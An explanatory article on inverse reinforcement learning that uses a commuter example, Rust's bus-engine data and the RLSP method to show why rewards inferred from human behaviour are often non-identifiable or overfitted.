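# Identifiability and overfitting when inferring rewards from human behaviour

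## What it means to infer a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone values from a record of what they did. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a designer supplies a numerical reward and a program learns by trial and error to get more of it. IRL reverses this by starting with the behaviour and inferring the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the examples of a labour economist with records of workers choosing between job offers, a health economist with physicians' treatment decisions, and an engineer with logs of expert helicopter pilots. These records contain situations and choices, but not the rewards.

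Inferring a reward from behaviour is difficult for two reasons. Different rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well, however long we observe it. An inferred reward can also fit a short record too closely, capturing things that happened only by chance while the person was being observed.

### A commuter with two places to be

Each day, a commuter is either at home or at work, and she either stays where she is or moves to the other place. Home and work are the *states*; staying and moving are the *actions*. A *transition probability* is the chance of reaching a particular next state, given the current state and action. Here moving always succeeds, so every transition probability is 0 or 1. If the trains failed one morning in ten, moving from home would take her to work with probability 0.9 and leave her at home with probability 0.1. A *trajectory* is the sequence of her states and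 actions, and a *policy* is the probability that she takes each action in each state. Mathematicians call this setup a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

A *reward function* gives each action in each state a number for how good that action is for a person at that moment. Suppose a day at work is worth 2 to her, a day at home is worth 0, and any journey subtracts 1. Staying at home then has a reward of 0, setting out for work −1, staying at work 2, and leaving work 1.

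If only today's reward counted, she should stay at home whenever she is there. But setting out today puts her at work tomorrow. The long-run value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of everything that follows. A *discount factor* between 0 and 1 multiplies the weight of a reward for each day of delay. Let hers be 0.5, so that tomorrow's reward counts half as much as today's, and the next day's a quarter as much. (This is very steep discounting for a real person, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.) A perfect planner with these numbers would go to work at the first opportunity and stay there.

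### Choices with some noise in them

Real records of people's decisions do not look like the work of perfect planners. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) studies Harold Zurcher, who decided when to replace engines at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. In the simplest model of his job, the best rule is to replace an engine once it passes a fixed mileage. Zurcher replaced engines at anywhere between 82,400 and 387,300 miles, a spread that no single threshold can produce.

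Even when behaviour is strictly optimal, it reveals very little about the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a reward that is the same everywhere makes every action optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour.

Analysts therefore need a *behavioural model*, an assumed rule by which a reward function produces a policy, that leaves room for variation. The usual choice is the *soft-optimal policy*, in which an action's probability rises exponentially with its long-run value, so that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones:

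$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\{Q(s,a)/\lambda\}}{\sum_{a'}\exp\{Q(s,a')/\lambda\}}$$

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\lambda\log\sum_{a}\exp\{Q(s,a)/\lambda\}$$

Here $s$ is a state, $a$ is an action, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that she takes $a$ in $s$. The sum over $a'$ covers every action available to her in $s$. The reward is $r(s,a)$, the discount factor is $\gamma$, and $p(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to the next state $s'$. $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of taking $a$ now and choosing soft-optimally afterwards. $V(s)$ is the value of being in $s$ before choosing, a smoothed version of the best $Q$ available there. $\lambda$ sets the amount of noise in her choices. When it is near zero she almost always takes the best action, and as it grows her choices become more random. Doubling $\lambda$ and all the rewards together does not change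 her behaviour, so analysts usually fix $\lambda$ at 1 and measure rewards in those units.

The second line is the soft Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. It looks circular, since today's value depends on tomorrow's, but it has exactly one solution. Start from any guess for $V$, work out $Q$, work out a new $V$ from that, and repeat; each round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor $\gamma$. For the commuter, with $\lambda = 1$, the process settles here:

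| State | Action | Immediate reward | Long-run value $Q$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Stay | 0 | 0.83 | 43% |
| Home | Move | −1 | 1.10 | 57% |
| Work | Stay | 2 | 4.10 | 91% |
| Work | Move | 1 | 1.83 | 9% |

At home, she is more likely to choose the action with the worse immediate reward. If she had cared only about today ($\gamma = 0$), she would have set out on 27% of mornings.

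Economists and machine learning researchers usually explain the noise in choices differently. Economists suppose that the commuter knows something each day that the analyst does not, such as that she has a sore throat or that a meeting has moved online. She takes the best action given what she knows, and her choices only look random to the analyst. Machine learning researchers usually suppose that she receives a bonus for entropy, meaning for keeping her choices spread out. This is an odd description of people, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say they see no clear reason why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. Kang proves that both explanations give every trajectory the same probability if the hidden daily shocks are independent and follow an extreme-value distribution. In that case, the two can't be distinguished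 from any record of states and actions, and the choice between them makes no difference to inference. Maximum causal entropy IRL, which uses the entropy explanation, was the most popular formulation in the field when Gleave and Toyer (2022) wrote *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Neither explanation covers the ways people with false beliefs or systematic biases depart from soft-optimal choice.

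With a policy in hand, the probability of a whole trajectory $\tau$ is a product of one factor for each thing that happened:

$$\Pr(\tau\mid r)=p_0(s_0)\,\pi(a_0\mid s_0)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\,\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The first factor, $p_0(s_0)$, is the probability of the person's *starting state*, and $T$ is the index of the last step. The full product, viewed as a function of the reward, is the *likelihood*, and the most common way to infer a reward is to look for the one that maximizes it. If the analyst already knows the environment, the transition factors are the same for every candidate reward, so only the choice factors affect which reward maximizes the likelihood.

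Suppose the commuter starts at home, moves, stays at work twice and then leaves. This trajectory has probability 0.57 × 0.91 × 0.91 × 0.09, or about 4.4%. The probability would be 3.9% for a commuter who had the same rewards but gave no weight to future ones, so four days of observation barely distinguish a commuter who plans ahead from one who doesn't.

### Two ways for the inference to fail

More days of observation would distinguish those two commuters, but not every pair of explanations. Cao and colleagues note that an analyst who watched forever could recover the policy by counting, because the share of days at home on which the commuter moves converges to its true value, as does the share for every other state and action. The policy still doesn't determine the reward, because it contains only two free numbers, one for each state, while her reward function contains four. A second reward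 function, with 0 for either choice at home, 1 for staying at work and −1 for leaving, yields exactly the probabilities in the table. Under the first reward function she dislikes the journey to work, while under the second she doesn't mind it.

A reward is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it, up to changes the analyst has declared harmless, such as adding the same constant to every reward value. Otherwise, it is *non-identifiable*.

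*Overfitting* is a separate failure, in which the inferred reward fits features of particular trajectories that do not come from the person's reward. Suppose the analyst sees only three days and the commuter spends all three at home, which happens about 8% of the time when the commuter starts there. No finite reward fits this record best, because the likelihood keeps rising however large the reward for staying at home becomes. A few more weeks of data would fix this.

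Considering too narrow a set of trajectories can cause the same problem. An observer who finds the commuter at work and assumes she was at home the day before has only one *consistent trajectory* to explain, a move from home to work, and so must infer a reward that favours moving. If she might have been at work all week, staying there explains the sighting equally well. Robohub's *learning preferences by looking at the world* proposes considering all the past trajectories compatible with the observed state and weighting each plausible reward by how many of them it explains. More sightings of the same kind would not help an observer who kept the wrong assumption about the day before.

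Both failures appear in the bus data. Rust fitted two versions of Zurcher, one who looks far ahead (a monthly discount factor of 0.9999) and one who thinks only of the current month (a discount factor of 0). He first let running costs take any value in each of 90 mileage bands. For the three newest groups of buses, with 3,864 monthly observations, the two versions fitted the replacement decisions equally well, each with a log-likelihood of −110.8. The data therefore cannot identify which version is right without a further assumption. When Rust assumed that costs rise in a straight line with mileage, the far-sighted version fitted better, with a log-likelihood of −132.4 against −134.7, a difference that chance would produce about 3% of the time. Under this assumption, costs rise with mileage about 23 times as steeply in the short-sighted version as in the far-sighted one.

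The 90-band version fits about 20 points better than the straight line, but Rust's test could not reject the straight line. The gain is no more than would be expected from so many free parameters fitting noise in the data.

### Why not simply copy the behaviour

If the aim is to act as the commuter does under the same conditions, her policy is enough and the ambiguity about her reward hardly matters. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) takes advantage of this with an algorithm that produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward.

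Inferring a reward is useful when conditions change. Suppose strikes make half the commuter's outward journeys fail, and a failed attempt carries the same penalty for her as a completed one. The old percentages no longer predict how often she will set out. The first reward function predicts that she will set out on 44% of mornings, while the second, which made the same predictions as the first before the strikes, predicts 54%. Using a reward from one environment to predict or choose behaviour in another is called *transfer*, and this is where non-identifiability causes problems.

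The Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, is that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so a model of the old rules is misleading about the new ones. Rawat and Rust illustrate it with Danish car taxes, which had been high for so long that past data contained too little variation to predict the effect of a cut. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead inferred car owners' preferences under the existing tax and simulated alternatives. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol could leave most Danes better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. Working out who would be better off requires knowing people's preferences, which a summary of their behaviour doesn't provide.

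Builders of AI systems have a similar reason to infer rewards. A program that acts on someone's behalf will meet situations in which nobody has seen that person choose. In slides on learning human preferences, Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman call the reward the "enduring cause" and the policy its "contingent effects", and set a long-term goal of building systems that help people with high-stakes decisions in novel circumstances. The largest published application is in route planning. According to Rawat and Rust, Google Maps fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

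### Where the problem came from

Control engineers were the first to pose the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked whether someone who observes an optimal control rule can recover the coefficients of the quadratic cost it minimises. Kalaba and Bellman's *An inverse problem in dynamic programming and automatic control* was published a year earlier, in 1963. Economists took up the question in the 1970s. Cao and colleagues single out a 1978 paper by Thomas Sargent, which applied it to firms' changing demand for labour.

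Rust combined these ideas in his study of Zurcher. Researchers had already written extensively about when managers *ought* to replace a deteriorating machine, given their costs. In a footnote, Rust described his own task as the "inverse" problem of inferring the costs from the replacements. His method, the nested fixed point algorithm, has an inner loop that solves the soft Bellman equation for one candidate set of costs and an outer loop that adjusts the candidate to raise the likelihood. Each evaluation took about four minutes on the desktop computer he used.

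Machine learning researchers came to the problem separately. Russell (1998) posed it in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Two of their three algorithms assume that the analyst knows the entire policy; the third works from a finite set of trajectories. All three face a problem they called degeneracy, in which the observed behaviour is optimal for a large set of rewards. To choose among these, they picked the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin, but the behaviour gives no reason to think this reward is the true one.

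Margin methods also suit clean demonstrations better than human ones, which are noisy and sometimes plainly suboptimal. From 2007 on, IRL researchers turned to probabilistic models, and by 2010 Brian Ziebart and colleagues had derived maximum causal entropy IRL, which uses the same choice rule that Rust had used for bus engines. Rawat and Rust call the two formulations nearly isomorphic. Economists, though, mostly want to predict the effects of a policy, while engineers mostly want a machine that performs well. The fields also differ in how they choose between rewards that explain the behaviour equally well. Economists often fix the reward of one action in each state in advance, for instance by setting the payoff of doing nothing to zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the model can still fit the behaviour perfectly while its rewards and its predictions for a changed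 world are wrong.

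## Working out which rewards explain the same behaviour

An analyst who can't identify the true reward can still work out the *feasible reward set*, which contains every reward function that would produce the observed policy under the assumed behavioural model. To set aside sampling error, suppose the analyst knows the policy exactly. Suppose the analyst also knows where each action leads, how steeply the person discounts the future and how noisy the person's choices are.

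This example reuses the commuter with new numbers. Moving still always succeeds, but her discount factor is now 0.9, so she gives future rewards more weight than before, and $\lambda$ is 1. The analyst knows how she behaves but nothing about her rewards. When she is at home, she sets out for work on 80% of mornings, and when she is at work, she stays on 90% of days.

### If she never made mistakes

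Suppose for a moment that she were a perfect planner who always went to work from home and always stayed there. The analyst might reject a constant reward, which fits any behaviour, as trivial and insist that her actions be strictly better than the alternatives. This barely helps. A reward of 1 for whatever she does in each state, and 0 for anything else, makes her policy the only optimal one. The same trick works for anyone with fixed habits, and it amounts to the theory that people like doing what they do. (Cao and colleagues let the size of the bonus vary freely from state to state, which goes too far. Someone who gets 1 for staying at home and 100 for staying at work would do better to move to work.)

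The whole feasible set for a perfect planner is easy to build using a result from *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023). Each state $s$ can be assigned any number $\Psi(s)$ as its long-run value. Each action the planner takes then gets the reward $\Psi(s)-\gamma\Psi(s')$, where $s'$ is the state it leads to, so that taking it delivers exactly the chosen value. Each action she avoids gets any reward lower than the same expression would give for it. The commuter's four rewards are therefore set by four free numbers, the values of two states and the shortfalls of two avoided actions. Her behaviour imposes two inequalities on these rewards and no equations.

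*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a deterministic policy shows which action has the highest expected value, but not how far behind the others are. Noise alone isn't enough to reveal these gaps. If a person took the best action except on one day in ten, when she picked at random, each serious mistake would be as common as each minor one, so an analyst couldn't tell from their frequency how much value each one lost.

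### The formula for a soft-optimal person

A soft-optimal person makes expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones, so the frequency of each mistake does measure its cost. Taking logarithms of the choice rule gives

$$\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

The commuter's choice frequencies give two equations in place of the two inequalities. She sets out from home four times as often as she stays there, so setting out must be worth $\log 4\approx1.39$ more to her in the long run. At work, she stays nine times as often as she leaves, so staying must be worth $\log 9\approx2.20$ more than leaving.

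These are equations about long-run value, though, and the analyst wants the immediate reward. The soft Bellman equation links the two, so substituting $r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)V(s')$ for $Q(s,a)$ and rearranging gives

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')+v(s).$$

Any reward that produces the policy must have this form, with $v$ equal to that reward's own value function $V$, so an analyst who knew $v$ could determine the reward. But the observed policy does not determine $v$. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues shows that for any choice of $v$, one number per state, the formula yields a reward that produces the observed policy and has $v$ as its value function.

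The proof takes a few lines. Choose any $v$, compute $r$ from the formula, and try $v$ as a guess in the soft Bellman equation for that reward:

$$\lambda\log\sum_a\exp\Big\{\tfrac1\lambda\Big(r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)v(s')\Big)\Big\}=\lambda\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{v(s)/\lambda}=v(s).$$

The terms in $v(s')$ cancel, and the last step works because the probabilities of her actions in a state add up to 1. The guess $v$ therefore satisfies the soft Bellman equation. That equation has exactly one solution, so $v$ must be the true value function for this reward. The difference $Q - V$ is then $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$, and the choice rule returns the policy the analyst started with. The argument requires a discount factor below 1 and a policy that gives every action positive probability, which a soft-optimal policy always does.

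Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, a reward function has $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$, because the last probability in each state follows from the others. That leaves $n$ numbers free, one for each state. In a problem the size of Rust's, with 90 mileage bands and two actions, the reward function has 180 numbers, and unlimited data would leave 90 of them free. Adding actions raises the share that the data can determine but still leaves one number free per state.

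Kang traces the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who had proved it in 2002 for choices driven by hidden daily shocks. The result doesn't depend much on the form of the noise. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts* shows that replacing the entropy bonus with any other strongly convex function of the policy changes the recovered reward but not the condition for identifying it. A deadline doesn't remove the ambiguity by itself. If the person acts for a fixed number of steps and her reward may change from step to step, the same formula holds with a separate, freely chosen $v$ for each step before the last.

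### Two rewards for one commuter

The simplest choice is to set $v$ to 0 everywhere, which makes each reward the logarithm of a probability. Another choice is $v(\text{home})=0$ and $v(\text{work})=5$. The reward for setting out then becomes −0.22 − 0.9 × 5 = −4.72, and the other three are calculated the same way.

| State | Action | Probability | Reward with $v=0$ | Reward with $v(\text{work})=5$ |
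|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Move | 80% | −0.22 | −4.72 |
| Home | Stay | 20% | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Work | Stay | 90% | −0.11 | 0.39 |
| Work | Move | 10% | −2.30 | 2.70 |

Both columns give exactly the same policy but describe very different people. In the first, she values being at work no more than being at home, and she sets out because she prefers setting out to sitting around. In the second, she dislikes the journey a good deal but puts up with it to get to work.

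An analyst can build the first column for anyone by taking logarithms of observed frequencies, without knowing anything about what the person wants. A perfect fit to the behaviour is therefore very weak evidence for a reward. Cao and colleagues argue that many IRL methods tacitly treat the person as short-sighted, because they assume that an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward alone.

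### Potential shaping

The difference between the two columns is an example of *potential shaping*, a change to the reward that shifts value between present and future and leaves the policy as it was. Pick a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, for each state, and replace the reward with

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\Phi(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s').$$

Here the potential $\Phi$ is 0 at home and 5 at work. On the morning she sets out for work, her reward falls by 4.5. The next day at work it rises by 5, which at a discount factor of 0.9 was worth exactly 4.5 on the morning she set out. If she stays at work, her reward also falls by another 4.5, leaving a net gain of 0.5. If she leaves, she keeps the full 5. Over any endless trajectory, the discounted changes cancel except for $\Phi$ of the starting state, which she receives whatever she does, so they can't influence her choices.

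Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies of a perfect planner in every environment. It accounts for all of the ambiguity for a soft-optimal person, but only part of it for a perfect planner, because the shortfalls are also unknown. In Kang's statement of the theorem, two rewards on states and actions produce the same soft-optimal policy if and only if some potential turns one into the other. For example, for the earlier commuter, whose discount factor was 0.5, a potential of −2 at work turns the reward function in which she dislikes the journey to work into the one in which she doesn't mind it.

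Shaping with a potential that has the same value $c$ in every state is harmless for nearly any purpose, because it adds $(1-\gamma)c$ to every reward and so only moves the zero point of the scale. This constant is one of the commuter's two free numbers. The other is the difference $d=v(\text{work})-v(\text{home})$, which is how much better off she is at work than at home, and we cannot infer it from her ordinary routine.

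### When the road closes

Now suppose the road to work closes, so that she ends up at home whether or not she tries to leave. She knows this, and trying to leave has the same immediate reward as before. Since both actions lead to the same place, they have the same future reward, and her choice depends only on their immediate rewards.

With the first column, the gap between moving and staying is −0.22 − (−1.61) = 1.39, and she tries to set out 80% of the time, as she always did. With the second, the gap is −4.72 − (−1.61) = −3.11, and she tries about 4% of the time. The predictions differ by 76 percentage points, even though no amount of data on her ordinary commuting could be used to distinguish the two rewards.

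These two aren't extreme cases chosen from a narrow range. For a general $d$, the predicted share is

$$\Pr(\text{move}\mid\text{home, road closed})=\frac{1}{1+\exp(0.9\,d-1.39)}.$$

With $d=1.54$ she tries half the time, and with $d=-5$ she tries 99.7% of the time. Every percentage strictly between 0 and 100 corresponds to some reward that fits her normal behaviour perfectly, so even an endless record of open-road days puts no limit on the forecast. A record of what she did during a closure would determine $d$, because each percentage corresponds to a single $d$.

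This happens because, as Cao and colleagues put it, long-run value combines the immediate reward with preferences over future states. When the road is open, setting out and being at work tomorrow always go together. The closure separates them, and the analyst has never seen her choose between them.

### Other models of noisy choice

Soft-optimal behaviour is also called maximum causal entropy behaviour. In *Boltzmann rationality*, a similar model common in IRL, a person also chooses actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their value. However, she values each action as if she would behave perfectly afterwards, while a soft-optimal person allows for her own future noise. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a traveller choosing between a direct train and a slightly faster route with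 several changes. A perfect planner takes the faster route, but someone who expects to miss a connection now and then may sensibly take the direct train. The entropy bonus roughly captures this caution.

For rewards that depend only on the state and the action, Skalse and colleagues prove that both models leave only potential shaping ambiguous. The perfect planner leaves more ambiguity, as we saw with the free shortfalls, so the analyst learns less from it than from the other two standard models.

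Two models of behaviour can leave the same ambiguity and still imply different rewards. If the commuter were Boltzmann-rational, one reward that fits her policy would be 0 for setting out and for staying at work, −1.39 for staying at home and −2.20 for leaving work. Compared with the first column of the table, this adds 0.22 to both actions at home and 0.11 to both actions at work. No potential can produce this difference, because one that adds the same amount to both actions at home must be equal in the two states, and would then add that amount at work as well. The two feasible sets have the same shape but no reward in common, so an analyst who assumes the wrong model searches a set that doesn't contain the true reward. The effect is small here, since a soft-optimal commuter with the Boltzmann reward would set out and stay at work at rates within two percentage points of those observed.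 How much larger it can get depends on how much the assumed model differs from the way the person actually chooses.

All of this assumes that the analyst knows the policy in every state. Trajectories show it only in states that the person can reach, so they don't constrain the rewards elsewhere. A perfect planner's trajectories cover even fewer states, because she may never visit some that she could easily reach. The rewards there can vary almost arbitrarily, as long as they don't make a detour into those states worthwhile.

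### When the reward depends on where an action leads

So far, the reward has depended only on the state and the action. But people often care about how an action turns out. A commuter may not mind setting out if she arrives, but may mind very much if she ends up back at home. To allow for this, Skalse and colleagues let the reward $R(s,a,s')$ depend on the next state too.

Within one environment, a person's choice depends only on the average reward over possible next states, because she chooses before she knows the outcome. The analyst can therefore replace $R(s,a,s')$ with that average, $r(s,a)$, without changing the predicted behaviour, but can't tell from the data how the average splits between outcomes. Skalse and colleagues call a change that moves reward between outcomes while preserving the average *S′-redistribution*, where S′ stands for the next state.

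Observed choices don't constrain the reward for an outcome that never happens. While the road is open, setting out never leaves the commuter at home, so the reward for setting out and staying put could be −1,000 or +1,000 without changing any observed choice. When the road closes, this becomes the only possible outcome of trying to move. The earlier forecasts of 80% and 4% assumed that a failed attempt has the same reward as a successful one. Without that assumption, even an analyst who knew $d$ could not predict what she would do.

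Much milder changes than a closure cause the same problem. Suppose trains from home normally succeed nine times in ten, and the data have established that the average reward for setting out is −1. A strike then cuts the success rate to one in two. If arriving has a reward of −3.75 and failing has a reward of 23.75, the old average is −1 and the new average is +10. If arriving has a reward of 1.25 and failing has a reward of −21.25, the old average is still −1, but the new average is −10. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, for any chosen value, some reward fits the old behaviour perfectly and has that average in the new environment. The proof uses the same arithmetic. The old and new averages give two linear equations in the rewards for the separate outcomes, and these equations always have a solution when the two probability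 distributions differ.

Read literally, the theorem rules out any guarantee for a reward moved to an environment where actions have even slightly different effects. Such forecasts are not always bad, however. The rewards in the strike example are bizarre, and hardly anyone would believe that a commuter enjoys being stranded that much. The theorem shows that the behaviour does not exclude these rewards, so the analyst has to exclude them using their own beliefs about which rewards are plausible. If the analyst requires the reward to depend only on the state and the action, S′-redistribution disappears, but in this two-state example all of potential shaping remains. Skalse and colleagues note that this restriction may or may not be warranted, and it is false for a person who hates being stranded.

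### Testing whether the ambiguity matters

A large feasible set is no problem if every reward in it leads to the same decision. Skalse and colleagues turn this into a test. Let $D(R)$ be the data that a reward $R$ would produce in unlimited quantity, and let $g(R)$ be the answer that the analyst wants to compute from it, such as a forecast or a recommended policy. The data are sufficient for the purpose if, for every pair of rewards,

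$$D(R_1)=D(R_2)\;\Longrightarrow\;g(R_1)=g(R_2).$$

All rewards compatible with the data must give the same answer for the intended use. A data source can therefore pass this test for one use and fail it for another. Analysts who use the test don't have to add assumptions until only one reward is left, which is the more common response to ambiguity and often unnecessary.

The table below compares the commuter's two rewards on five questions. The policy values in the second row exclude any entropy bonus.

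| Question | Reward with $v=0$ | Reward with $v(\text{work})=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| What is the best policy on the open road? | Go to work and stay | Go to work and stay |
| Starting at home, how much better is that than never leaving home? | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| How often would she set out if she could no longer leave work? | 78% | 78% |
| How often would she try to set out if the road closed? | 80% | 4% |
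| How often would she set out if she stopped caring about the future? | 80% | 4% |

A single disagreement between rewards is enough to fail the test, so the last two questions cannot be answered from the data. The first three rows need a general argument, because a third reward might differ even when two agree. For the best policy, the argument is that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited trajectories from any one of a perfect planner, a Boltzmann-rational person or a soft-optimal person are enough to compute an optimal policy in the environment where the trajectories were collected.

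The second and third rows rest on results from *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026). Shaping raises or lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, the average potential of the starting state, so the difference in value between two policies is the same for every reward in the feasible set. An analyst can therefore use the logarithm of the observed policy as a stand-in reward and get the right difference without finding the true reward. The stand-in also correctly predicts what the person would do with fewer options, such as a doctor choosing from a shorter list of permitted treatments.

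Compatible rewards all give the same forecast when an option is removed, but they can disagree when an option leads somewhere new. If leaving work is no longer possible, the remaining actions lead where they always did, and every compatible reward predicts that the commuter will set out on 78% of mornings. If the road closes, the commuter can still set out but ends up somewhere else, and the forecast can be anything, depending on which compatible reward is used. An analyst predicting the effect of a new policy should work out early on which of these changes the policy makes. Van der Laan and colleagues add that the discount factor must also stay the same for the forecasts to agree. The last row of the table shows why, since a person with no interest in the future chooses by immediate reward alone, as the commuter does when both actions lead home.

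Some questions fail the test even without a forecast. One is whether the commuter prefers setting out to staying at home, leaving aside where setting out gets her. The answer depends on the sign of the difference between two rewards, which is opposite in the two columns. This is the more serious case for Skalse and Abate, who are mainly interested in learning people's true motives.

The test also works for data other than behaviour. Suppose the analyst asks the commuter to compare short pieces of trajectory, and the probability that she picks one rises with its total reward according to the same exponential rule. She would pick one morning's setting out over nothing at all 44% of the time under the first reward and 0.9% under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward of every transition that can happen. The reward of a transition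 that can't happen, such as setting out on an open road and ending up at home, remains undetermined. If she compared only complete, endless trajectories that start at home, the two rewards would again be indistinguishable, because the deposits and refunds cancel over each trajectory.

These results depend heavily on the assumed pattern of mistakes in her answers, and on asking each question often enough to learn the exact probability of each answer. If she answered with perfect consistency, the analyst would learn how she ranks the trajectories but not how much she prefers one to another. In some environments, the ranking isn't enough to find the best policy, even if the environment stays the same.

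## Deciding where and when the observed person began

An analyst who has only a few trajectories, or a single sighting, needs to know where the person started, unlike one who knows her whole policy. Without an assumption about where the commuter was the day before, the observer who found her at work would not have had to infer that she liked moving. A wrong assumption about how long she had been acting can distort the inference in the same way.

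In the most extreme case, a robot arrives in a house and sees a single *observed state*, with no record of what the occupant did. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that even this state contains evidence about the occupant's reward. In their main example, Alice has been walking around a room with an intact vase in the middle. Vases break easily and stay broken, so a careless person would probably have broken it by now, which suggests that Alice probably cares about it. But this only follows if she was near the vase for long enough to have had a chance to break it.

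### Summing over possible pasts

Their method, *Reward Learning by Simulating the Past* (RLSP), is maximum causal entropy IRL with almost all of the trajectory missing. It describes each state $s$ by a list of numbers $f(s)$, called *features*, such as the number of broken vases or whether Alice is on a carpet. The reward of a state is a weighted sum of its features, $r(s)=\theta\cdot f(s)$, and RLSP tries to infer the weights $\theta$. Alice acts for $T$ steps, doesn't discount the future, and follows a soft-optimal policy $\pi_t$, which can change over time because she has fewer steps left.

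Let $s_0$ be her starting state and $s_T$ the observed state. The probability that the robot finds $s_T$ is the total probability of all the ways she could have got there:

$$\Pr(s_T\mid\theta)=\sum_{s_0,a_0,s_1,\dots,a_{T-1}}p_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t,\theta)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Here $p_0$ is a prior over starting states. If the robot knows where Alice began, $p_0$ is 1 for that state and 0 for all the others. If it has no information about this, a uniform prior gives every state the same probability.

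RLSP looks for the weights that make the observed state most probable, by starting from some guess and repeatedly moving $\theta$ in the direction that raises the log-likelihood. When every action has a certain outcome, that direction is

$$\nabla_\theta\log\Pr(s_T\mid\theta)=\sum_{\tau}\Pr(\tau\mid s_T,\theta)\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}f(s_t)-F_\theta(s_0)\right].$$

The sum runs over every past $\tau$ that ends in $s_T$. The first term in the brackets counts the features along that past. The second, $F_\theta(s_0)$, is the count we would expect from someone who started in the same place with the current weights and was free to end up anywhere. If consistent pasts contain more carpet than this person would be expected to walk on, the weight on carpet goes up. (When outcomes are uncertain, another term corrects for luck, because Alice chose each action before she knew what it would lead to.)

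Each past counts in proportion to its probability given the observed state and the current weights, so the set of plausible pasts shifts as the weights change. Three actions over ten steps give 59,049 action sequences from each starting state. RLSP avoids listing them by working forward one step at a time. At each step, it stores the probability of each state and a running total of the gradient over all the pasts that lead there. A Gaussian prior on the weights stops them from growing large on weak evidence.

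### A corridor with a carpet

The calculation can be done by hand for a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, with a carpet in cell 2. At each step a person moves left, moves right or stays, and if she walks into a wall she stays where she is. She acted for two steps and is now in cell 3. The only feature is whether she is on the carpet, and the analyst wants to know whether she likes it.

When the carpet weight is zero, she is indifferent and picks each of the three actions with probability 1/3. If the analyst knows that she began in cell 1, the only consistent path is 1, 2, 3, which includes one moment on the carpet. An indifferent person who starts in cell 1 has a 1/3 chance of being on the carpet after one step and a 1/3 chance after two, so the expected count is 2/3. The gradient is therefore 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, and the analyst begins to infer that she likes carpet.

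If she could have begun anywhere, there are nine consistent paths. Four touch the carpet, and all nine are equally likely when the weight is zero. The table groups them by starting cell and counts moments on the carpet, including the start and the end.

| Starting cell | Consistent paths | Average carpet count on these paths | Expected count if indifferent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | +1/3 |
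| 2 | 2 | 3/2 | 5/3 | −1/6 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/3 | 5/9 | −2/9 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 1/9 | −1/9 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over the nine paths, the carpet count is 45/81 and the expected count is 53/81, so the gradient is −8/81, or about −0.10. She looks fond of carpet only when she starts from cell 1. From cells 2, 3 and 4, she spent slightly less time on carpet than an indifferent person would have.

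The gradient at zero gives only a direction, so the best weight has to be found by maximising the likelihood. With the known start, the likelihood peaks at a weight of +0.69, where the chance of finding her in cell 3 is 12.5%, compared with 11.1% if she were indifferent. With the uniform prior, it peaks at about −1.0, where that chance is 20.8%, compared with 20.0% for an indifferent person and 20.2% for someone with an unlimited dislike of carpet. An analyst who reported this peak would conclude on almost no evidence that she fairly strongly dislikes carpet. A Gaussian prior on the weight, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, shrinks the two estimates to +0.23 and −0.08.

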